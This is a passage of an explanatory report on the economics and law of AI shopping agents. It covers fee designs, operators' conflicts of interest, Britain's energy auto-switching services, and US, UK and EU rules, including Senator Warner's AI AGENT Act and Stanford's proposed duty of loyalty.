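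A bank might pay for an agent in order to keep its customers. Nationwide's *Try a free 6-month subscription with Switchd* offers the building society's members six free months of a service that moves households to cheaper energy tariffs. Santander also helps customers switch, but its *You’ve got the power* (2026) says the bank may get commission when they do. An employer that paid for an agent would have less reason to care which headphones its staff buy, but they may not want it to know, and they would probably lose the agent when they changed jobs.

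Australia's energy regulator runs Energy Made Easy without taking commission. Suppliers have to give it their tariffs in a standard form, which makes comparison fairly easy. A public agent that shopped for everything would have no such data for most products, and finding better products wouldn't increase its budget.

### A fee that rewards the wrong headphones

Charging the buyer doesn't make an agent loyal, because the operator may earn more when the agent makes a worse choice. Suppose the operator charges the buyer 20% of what the agent saves her from the list price. The agent can get one pair of headphones, listed at $180, for $120. An equally good pair always sells for $100. The operator earns $12 on the first pair and nothing on the second, so it has a reason to pick the first. The buyer would then pay $132, including the fee, when she could have paid $100 for the other pair.

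A seller can exploit this fee without paying the operator anything. If the maker raises the list price to $240 and still sells for $120, the fee doubles to $24. Other ways of charging change what the operator earns on each pair:

| Fee | Pair cut from $180 to $120 | Equal pair that always sells for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the saving off list price | $12 | $0 |
| $5 per purchase | $5 | $5 |
| 20% of the saving below a fixed $150 benchmark | $6 | $10 |

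A flat fee removes the operator's reason to prefer a worse deal for the buyer, but gives it no reason to look hard for a better one. If the fee is charged per purchase, the operator also earns money only when the agent buys something. A monthly subscription avoids that problem, but the operator keeps the most money from subscribers who rarely use the agent.

The fixed benchmark ranks the two pairs correctly. It has to be the same for every pair, and somebody other than the operator or the sellers should set it before the search, perhaps from the average price of headphones that meet the request. Even then, it rewards low prices at the expense of quality, so a flimsy $80 pair would earn the operator $14.

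Refunding the fee when the buyer returns her purchase helps with that. If 40% of buyers return the flimsy pair and 5% return the $100 pair, the operator earns an average of $8.40 on the first and $9.50 on the second. But a refund can't help with a battery that fades after 18 months.

None of these fees stops the operator from also taking commissions from sellers. A subscription gives it more to lose if a user leaves because it steered her, but it still profits from steering her if she is unlikely to notice.

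### Would people pay?

In Anthropic's office market, 46% of survey respondents said they would pay for such an agent. Sixty-one people started the survey and 52 finished it, so that is fewer than 30 people. The respondents were volunteers from an AI company, who may be keener on such agents than most people. Anthropic doesn't report how much they would pay, and answering yes didn't commit them to paying.

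Far fewer people pay for AI assistants when a free version is available. OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers among about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one in twelve (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The subscriber total includes business plans. The last figure for consumers alone, from February, was more than 50 million subscribers when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, or between 5% and 6% (eWeek, *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*).

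Those subscribers were paying for a general assistant, so the figures don't show how many people would pay for loyalty in particular, but they do suggest who could sell it. Someone who already pays $20 a month for ChatGPT gets Dots at no extra cost. A new company charging $5 for a shopping agent would have to persuade that person that the agent's loyalty, which would be hard to check, was worth another $5.

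### What happened to Britain's energy-switching services

British households have already had a choice between an automatic buyer they paid and one that sellers paid. Energy suppliers typically moved customers to an expensive default tariff when a fixed deal ended. From 2016, several auto-switching services offered to watch the market and keep moving customers to better deals without their having to do anything.

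Flipper charged the user £25 a year and took no commission from suppliers. It also promised to waive the fee unless it saved her at least £50, according to loveMONEY's *Energy bills*. Her existing tariff was a better benchmark for that saving than a shop's list price, because she could see it on her bill. But the fee didn't depend on finding the cheapest deal. A household paying £1,200 a year owed Flipper the same £25 whether its new tariff cost £1,100 or £900.

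Most of Flipper's competitors were free to users and took commission. Andrew Long, who founded one of them, Switchcraft, expected more people to use a free service. He argued that most of the saving came from leaving the default tariff and that finding the cheapest deal was "fine tuning", as New Power's *New launch means consumers have a handful of auto-switching options* reports.

Which? tested how much of that fine tuning the free services missed. In December 2019 it got quotes from three of them for three imaginary households. For the household with medium energy use, at least 18 tariffs on the market were cheaper than anything the services offered. For the one with low use, a service recommended a tariff that cost £216 a year more than the cheapest. That difference would have covered Flipper's fee, by then £30, seven times over. But Which? didn't test Flipper, so nobody knows whether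 it would have found the cheapest tariff. (Which? also had a switching service of its own to promote.)

Long was right about what people would use. Ingrams reports that by early 2020, the free Look After My Bills had around 200,000 members and Flipper had 30,000. Price wasn't the only difference, because an appearance on the television programme *Dragons' Den* had helped Look After My Bills. Flipper's customers would have brought in at most £900,000 a year, and for that money it also submitted their meter readings and chased refunds from their old suppliers.

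Flipper first became insolvent in June 2017, when energy was still cheap. The consumer campaigner James Daley called it a good business but said people were nervous about paying up front to save money (Kubiak, 2017, *Pay upfront energy switching site Flipper enters administration*). The utility company Wessex Water bought Flipper within two weeks.

Taking commission did not guarantee survival either. Labrador, which charged users nothing, went into administration in March 2019, and another company bought it. An executive at Switchd, a competitor with paying members, told Utility Week (2019) that suppliers were becoming less willing to pay commission to switching services.

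Flipper closed for good in 2021, after wholesale energy prices soared and suppliers withdrew their cheap tariffs, leaving nothing worth switching to. Utility Week's *Autoswitching service ceases trading* reports that several comparison sites that relied on commission stopped comparing energy for the same reason. An AI agent that also buys headphones and flights would be much less exposed to trouble in one market.

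The crisis also showed that a service can work for the buyer and still choose badly. Flipper said 18,000 of its customers had been with suppliers that failed. The regulator moved such customers to new suppliers, so nobody lost power, but many ended up paying more. The same happened to customers of the free services. loveMONEY's *Energy bills* (2021) describes two automatic switches to small suppliers that soon went bust. Its writer would have avoided unfamiliar suppliers if choosing alone, but didn't object when a service suggested them.

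People are switching again, with more than 250,000 electricity accounts switched each month in 2025 and 2026, according to NimbleFins' *Energy Switching Guide*. But automatic help has been slower to return. MoneySavingExpert relaunched its Cheap Energy Club without the service that used to pick a tariff for the user, according to *Cheap Energy Club is back*.

### Financial advisers and car brokers

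Fee-only financial advisers take no commissions, so they don't earn more by recommending an expensive annuity. But many charge about 1% a year of the money they manage, which creates another conflict. If a client withdraws $200,000 from her investments to pay off her mortgage, such an adviser loses about $2,000 a year in fees. An adviser who charges by the hour has no stake in that decision but earns more by taking longer to answer.

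CarBargains, a service from the American nonprofit Consumers' Checkbook, has charged car buyers a flat fee to make local dealers bid against each other. TrueCar is free to the buyer because dealers pay it, and it has served far more people. A service like CarBargains is easier to sell for cars than for most other goods because the possible savings are larger. A 3% discount on a $40,000 car saves the buyer $1,200, which easily covers a fee of a few hundred dollars. The same discount on $150 headphones saves $4.50. An agent for everyday shopping therefore has to be very cheap to run, or spread one subscription over many purchases.

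### Costs, access and mistakes

Shahidi and colleagues argue that suppliers of AI agents will have less pricing power than human agents, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Running the software costs more than copying it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up* that Dots were initially available only on the $100 plan because they needed a lot of computing power. OpenAI has since cut the cost of running them, partly by sending tasks to cheaper models. Forlini reports that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

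A flat fee gives an operator a reason to cut these costs. Suppose a quick search costs the operator 10 cents and a thorough one 50 cents. A user who makes 20 requests a month then costs it $2 with quick searches or $10 with thorough ones. On a $5 subscription, only the quick searches are profitable, and she may never know about the better headphones that a thorough one would have found. Charging her the actual cost of each search would remove the operator's reason to skimp, but she would have to decide in advance whether a thorough search was worth another 40 cents.

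The agent also needs access to shops' websites. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) asks websites to make sure they don't block agents by accident, and *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) notes that some retailers ban them on purpose. Paying a commission gives a shop some reason to cooperate, since an agent that earns from the sale has a reason to bring more customers. A builder that refuses commissions can offer only its users' business, which isn't much when it has few users. But independence can also give users more choice. Flipper said it could move customers to tariffs that comparison sites didn't offer, because it had no commercial ties to suppliers.

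A shopping agent may need passwords and a way to pay. Dots can sign in with details from a password manager, and Wallet gives the shop a substitute for the card number, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real number. The user approves each purchase with a security check, such as a fingerprint. A small cooperative would probably have to rent a similar system, and a person running OpenClaw has to protect the passwords herself.

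Mistakes also add to the operator's costs. On ShellBench, a test based on more than 10 million anonymised real interactions, the most advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed over a third of everyday tasks in November 2026. The figure comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026). Most failed tasks don't end in a wrong purchase, but even a few wrong purchases are expensive for a small operator. If an agent makes two $150 purchases a month for each user, and the operator has to cover the full price of the 1% that go wrong, mistakes cost it $3 per user a month, more than half of a $5 subscription.

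### Adding commissions later

Switchd shows how a company that starts with users' money can end up taking sellers' money too. In 2018 it took regular payments from its members instead of commission, and it had about 1,000 accounts. By 2020 it also had a free plan, which moved people only to suppliers that paid it commission. Its paid plans, at £1.99 to £4.99 a month, gave access to far more suppliers. Money to the Masses' *Look After My Bills Review* later described Switchd as earning money from both commission and subscriptions. The same review recommended its paid service for people who cared most about price, because the subscriptions let it offer every available deal. (The review's links to Switchd carried the asterisk that the site puts on links to its partners.)

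An agent can take both subscriptions from users and payments from suppliers and still be loyal. If the paid plan really ranks every tariff by price, the user gets the cheapest one whether or not its supplier pays. But she can't rule out that the agent has a motive to steer her toward suppliers that do pay, and people who can't afford the subscription choose from fewer tariffs.

The temptation grows with the number of users. Suppose a million people each pay $60 a year and spend $2,000 through the agent. A 2% commission would add $40 million to the operator's $60 million in fees without adding customers. A company that is losing money will find that hard to refuse. Forlini cites reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and is struggling to reach its latest fundraising target. Owen notes a CNBC report that Wallet purchases could eventually become a new source of revenue.

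An operator could make it expensive to start taking money from sellers by promising in its contracts to refund a full year's fees to every user if it ever did. The refunds would cost the operator in the example $60 million, more than it would earn from a year of commissions. Several years of commissions would be worth more than that, so the refund would have to grow with the time a user had been paying. The promise would also be worthless if nobody could see the operator's accounts.

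The operator could instead accept commissions and pass them on to the buyer in full. In the earlier example, the commission was 8% on a $120 pair and 2% on an equally good $100 pair. After the rebate, the pairs would cost the buyer $110.40 and $98. She would still be better off with the cheaper pair, and the operator would earn nothing extra by picking the other one.

### Could a million users bargain together?

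A loyal agent with many users could pool their orders to get a lower price than any of them could get alone. Suppose 10,000 of them want headphones this month and would be equally happy with either of two pairs. Each pair costs its maker $90 and sells for $150. If the orders split evenly, each maker earns $300,000. The agent instead asks both makers for a bid and promises all 10,000 orders to the lower bidder. A maker that wins at $130 earns $400,000, and the users save $20 each. The loser sells nothing, so it has a strong reason to bid below $130.

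This works only if the agent can deliver the orders. If so many users insist on the other pair that the winner still sells only 5,000, it gains nothing by cutting its price. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, had a similar problem in 2018, when it arranged for a switching company to negotiate a special tariff for 50,000 customers of one large supplier. About 22% of them switched. That was far better than in the control group, where fewer than 3% did, but a supplier bidding for 50,000 households could count on only about 11,000. An AI agent with permission to switch its users automatically could promise nearly all of them and should get a better price.

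Group bargaining suits things that many people buy in nearly the same form, such as electricity, broadband or a particular phone. It suits headphones less well, because a commuter may want noise cancelling while someone else wants a pair for the gym. The agent would have to ask each user which compromises they would accept for $20, and leave out anyone who would rather have their first choice.

The bargaining power that gets users a discount could also earn the operator a commission. The winning maker doesn't care whether it takes $20 off each pair or keeps the price at $150 and pays the operator $200,000. Sellers will pay the operator more if its agent can bring them more users.

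## What does the law require of a company that runs a buyer's agent?

A human agent hired to find a buyer a house or a painting usually owes her a duty of loyalty. The agent has to put her interests first in that task, and if the agent secretly takes money from the seller, she can generally sue to recover it. An AI agent doesn't come with that duty, even though it is called an agent.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

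The law treats software as a tool of the person using it, so the program can't owe anyone loyalty. The Ninth Circuit similarly called Perplexity's shopping agent a tool. Suing the program would also achieve nothing, because it has no money.

The company that runs the program is a better candidate for a duty of loyalty. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose the duty on it, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. But someone who tells a human broker to buy a painting for under $10,000 doesn't supervise the bidding either, so a court might still decide that a company buying goods on its customers' instructions is their agent. However, operators can deny any such relationship in their terms of service, and none of the terms that Greenwood surveyed included a duty of loyalty. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that legislators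 or regulators would have to impose one.

### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. An operator would clearly violate the ban if it advertised its agent as working only for the user while commissions changed what the agent picked. Public promises therefore have some legal force. OpenAI has promised that advertisers' money won't influence ChatGPT's answers, and the FTC could act if that proved false.

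Deception is harder to prove when an operator promises nothing, although hiding an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC could instead call the steering unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Suppose an operator steers 50,000 buyers and each loses $20. The FTC can count a small harm to many people as substantial, and buyers can't easily avoid steering they can't see. But the operator would argue that commissions pay for a free agent, and the FTC would have to show that this benefit was worth less than the $1 million buyers lost.

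Genasci Smith and colleagues think the FTC's recent unfairness cases, over manipulative web design and apps that collected too much data, could be precedents for acting against disloyal agents. The 2024 AI cases they list were about exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer".

The FTC's endorsement guidance also calls for disclosing any connection to the seller that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of the endorsement. The guidance seems to cover a chatbot that earns a commission on headphones it recommends. It may not cover an agent that simply orders the headphones, because the agent makes no recommendation to the buyer. The guidance explains how the FTC interprets the law and carries no penalties of its own.

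Penalties are generally weak. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of the agency's main ways to get refunds for consumers.

### The United Kingdom

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 9, 2026) discusses the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant". It concludes that an agent that steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is "likely to be unlawful" under existing law, which is concerned with the effect on people's decisions, not with the technology.

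The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a company is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A company that runs its agent on someone else's model therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming how the developer trained it. A company that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and have to compensate customers. The CMA can now impose such fines itself, whereas Australia's regulator had to take Trivago to court, and more than two years passed between the ruling and the penalty.

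Most of the guidance is about businesses that use agents to handle their own customers' refunds and queries. Its closest example to a buyer's agent is a service whose AI finds the cheapest deals. The results should match what the customer asked for, and the service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. Those disclosures would expose an agent that searches only shops that pay a commission. The guidance would help less when a buyer asks for headphones for a noisy train, because the $149 pair and the $179 pair may both match her request.

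A platform that favours its own products may also break competition law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists self-preferencing and restrictions on rival agents among the possible abuses by dominant companies.

The CMA and three other regulators cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of October 30, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how existing law applies to personal agents. On November 16 the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers on what the regulators expect of companies launching these products. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the DRCF's complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

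Some agents will also need to follow financial rules. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is for technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange borrowing, payments or investments. An agent that only picks a television might stay outside those rules, but arranging a loan to pay for it could bring the agent under them.

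### The European Union

EU consumer law bans misleading practices too, and it is more specific about rankings. Since 2022, its list of practices that are always unfair has included showing search results without clearly disclosing that a seller paid for a higher position. Services that let people search across several sellers must also explain the main factors behind the ranking. These rules fit better when an agent presents a shortlist than when it buys without showing any results.

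The Digital Markets Act restricts self-preferencing, but only by companies the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, such as Google and Amazon, and only in their designated services. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar products from other companies. The Act's definition of ranking includes presenting just one result, so a gatekeeper couldn't avoid the rule by having its assistant name a single pair of headphones. The US display rule for airlines, by contrast, applies only to a screen that shows more than one airline.

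A gatekeeper whose agent favours Sony because Sony pays is not self-preferencing, but the Digital Markets Act also requires gatekeepers to rank products on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. An independent operator that takes commissions isn't a gatekeeper, so only consumer law would apply to it.

The European Commission has also scheduled a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of 2026, to deal with manipulative design and unfair personalisation, among other things. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act creates no obligations for operators yet.

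| What the operator does | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to serve only the buyer but lets commissions influence picks | Deceptive | Misleading | Misleading |
| Hides that sellers pay for a better position | Probably deceptive | Likely unlawful if it harms buyers | Always unfair in search results |
| Favours its own products | Possibly unfair | Possibly an abuse, if it is dominant | Banned in gatekeepers' designated services |
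| Discloses its commissions clearly but still picks the worse product | Probably lawful | Uncertain | Uncertain |

A duty of loyalty would change the last row most, because an operator could no longer defend a bad pick by saying it had disclosed its commissions.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill on July 21. The draft would require large platforms to admit outside agents and require those agents to serve their users (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main parts in the introduced version.

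The draft gives users of a large platform the right to appoint an agent to act for them there "on the same terms as a user". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Such a platform would have to give outside agents access on fair terms, make that access functionally equivalent to what its own agent gets, and charge no more than is reasonable for the cost and risk. Goodman traces the idea to a 1968 ruling that made American telephone monopolies let customers attach other companies' devices to the network, and warns that similar EU rules have been difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple.

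Amazon could still refuse Meta's Muse on security grounds, but it would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give Meta 14 days to fix the problem. The FTC could overrule an arbitrary refusal. AI services also count as platforms, so ChatGPT might have to admit other companies' agents.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill is written as if agents will connect to platforms through a separate interface, and doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. Perplexity's Comet works that way, and most agent orders on Forter's network go through shops' ordinary web pages. The bill might therefore not cover much of the buying that agents do now. Its definition also includes only agents that deal with a large platform, so an agent that shopped for a mattress only at small shops would have no duties to its users under the bill.

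### What the agent would owe its user

Under the draft, an agent with the user's authority is a "custodial user agent". It must not handle the user's purchases in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". It also must not cause the user any reasonably foreseeable harm or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records and not use the user's data for advertising or profiling.

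The first of these duties bans only choices that benefit the agent, which the draft defines as software. A commission benefits the company behind the agent, which the draft calls the "provider". A court would probably apply the ban to providers anyway, and the duties on harm and reasonable expectations would cover most steering. But the bill should still name the provider, because the provider has the conflict of interest.

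Users can't waive these duties by contract or any other form of consent. That is stricter than ordinary agency law, in which a client who knows about her agent's conflict of interest can agree to it. But the bill doesn't ban commissions. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* suggests that providers could charge users, show ads that don't rely on tracking them, or potentially earn affiliate commissions, as long as the agent doesn't put its own interests above the user's. An operator could therefore collect $14.32 on the $179 headphones if the agent chose them for their noise cancelling rather than for the commission.

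The provider would be responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, which is something an audit can prove. A buyer with a single bad pair of headphones would get little help. She could complain to the FTC, but the draft doesn't give her a right to sue.

She also wouldn't know who pays for an honest mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive one than she expected. The bill doesn't settle when an agent's order binds its user, or how to divide the loss between the user, the seller, the platform and the provider. The draft creates a working group on agents' mistakes and misuse, but its job is to protect businesses and the government.

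### The register and the certifiers

Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the platforms' new access points. The draft lets providers register by vouching for themselves, and the FTC or a certifier then has 180 days to evaluate them, so an agent might shop for that long before anyone checked it. The FTC could remove a provider that breached its duties.

An independent certifier's approval would count in the provider's favour in court, but the FTC could not recognise a certifier that got most of its revenue from any single provider or platform. A certifier could still get all its revenue from companies it judges, for example 40% from one and 30% from each of two others.

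The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so unless both chambers pass it within weeks, a member will have to introduce it again. Warner's earlier attempt to open up large platforms, the ACCESS Act of 2019, never became law.

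### Stanford's four obligations

Genasci Smith and colleagues, in their brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, would place the duty of loyalty directly on the companies that develop and run an agent. It would include at least four obligations:

1. **Disclose conflicts.** Companies would disclose referral fees, affiliate deals, revenue sharing and any other commercial relationship that could influence the agent.
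2. **Don't steer.** The agent must not push users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
3. **Keep data for the task.** Any other use, including advertising and model training, would require the user's informed consent.
4. **Ask before high-stakes actions.** In areas such as finance, the agent would need the user's approval before acting.

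The third obligation would apply even when the buyer loses nothing. A lawyer who trades shares using a client's secrets breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client is not harmed, and Genasci Smith and colleagues would extend this rule to an operator that gathers commercial intelligence from its users' purchases. A plausible example would be a marketplace that used customers' requests to buy at $150 when setting its own prices.

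They include disclosure but don't think it is enough. It helps only consumers who have the time and skill to evaluate it and somewhere else to go if they dislike the terms. People can also let agents handle routine steps such as accepting a website's terms and conditions, in which case a warning in those terms would reach only the agent whose loyalty is in question, not the consumer.

The proposal is narrower than Warner's bill. It would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties, and would apply only to tasks the user has delegated. It follows a 1974 law on employee benefits, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. An agent that chose a pension would come under the duty long before one that chose headphones. The proposal covers the areas where mistakes do the most harm, but it leaves out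 everyday shopping, where each loss is too small for the buyer to pursue.

### Can anyone tell disloyalty from a mistake?

Loyalty is hard to specify. Goodman observes that people weigh price and quality against status, ethics and looks, and that an agent may have to guess how a buyer does this. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar whom Goodman cites, finds that the traditional duty of loyalty is hard to apply to AI agents.

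This objection is serious against a broad duty to serve the user's best interests, but much weaker against a rule that payments must not change the choice. It is possible to check whether a commuter's agent picks different headphones when a maker starts paying without knowing which headphones are best for her. Warner's draft includes the broad duty as well, and its ban on "any reasonably foreseeable harm" could apply to an operator whose agent simply misinterpreted "noisy train".

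Goodman also considers the auditing tools too immature for what the bill demands. There are no reliable records of agents' reasons, and when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. Goodman doesn't think this rules out the bill's approach, because a legal requirement can lead to better tools if the government also supports auditing science and standards. A paired audit doesn't need the agent's reasons, but the law would have to require operators to cooperate with it.

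Most breaches would still go undetected, so penalties have to be large enough to make up for that. Suppose an operator with $60 million in revenue earns $380,000 by steering 50,000 purchases, and its users lose $1 million. The maximum British fine would be $6 million, and compensation could add $1 million. Steering would still be profitable on average if the chance of getting caught were below about 5.4%. A conglomerate could face a larger fine, because the cap depends on its whole turnover.

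Warner's draft would count every affected user as a separate violation. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of its rules, so steering 50,000 buyers could in theory cost the operator over $2.5 billion. Courts would impose far less, but the threat would be serious even for a small operator.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Registration, security reviews and record-keeping cost a company with a billion users very little per user, while a new company might need to hire a lawyer before it had any customers. The fiduciary duty for brokers that Bhattacharya and colleagues studied led fewer of the affected firms to enter the market. The draft also treats people as providers even if they run agents only for themselves, so someone using OpenClaw on her own laptop would have to register with the FTC to use the platforms' new entrances.

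The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) argues that the right of access would let startups compete "on equal terms with the biggest tech companies". Being shut out of Amazon probably hurts a new operator more than filling in a form does. An operator that takes nothing from sellers also has less to disclose and prove. Lawmakers could reduce the burden further by applying the ban on steering to everyone but requiring audits only above a certain number of users, and by exempting people who run their own agents.

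The duties might hurt some large companies most. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to strain businesses that depend on targeted advertising and to push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. Those pricing models would reduce the conflict of interest, but people who use free agents today might have to pay.

### Is existing law enough?

The CMA calls existing British law a strong foundation and warns that sweeping regulation could hold back innovation. Its case is reasonable for Britain, where it can impose large fines and has already concluded that harmful steering is probably illegal. A new duty would add little if the CMA used those powers against an operator that disclosed its commissions and steered people anyway. But British regulators aren't fully satisfied with current oversight. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports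 that the DRCF found agents were blurring liability, consent and user control.

The argument is weaker in the United States, where the FTC would first have to persuade a court that steering is unfair and then find a way to recover money for buyers. A statute would save the FTC much of that work.

Goodman raises another problem with giving the job to the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. An FTC that answers to the president would control which companies' agents could use the new entrances to the largest platforms. Outside certifiers would only partly reduce that control, because the FTC would choose them.
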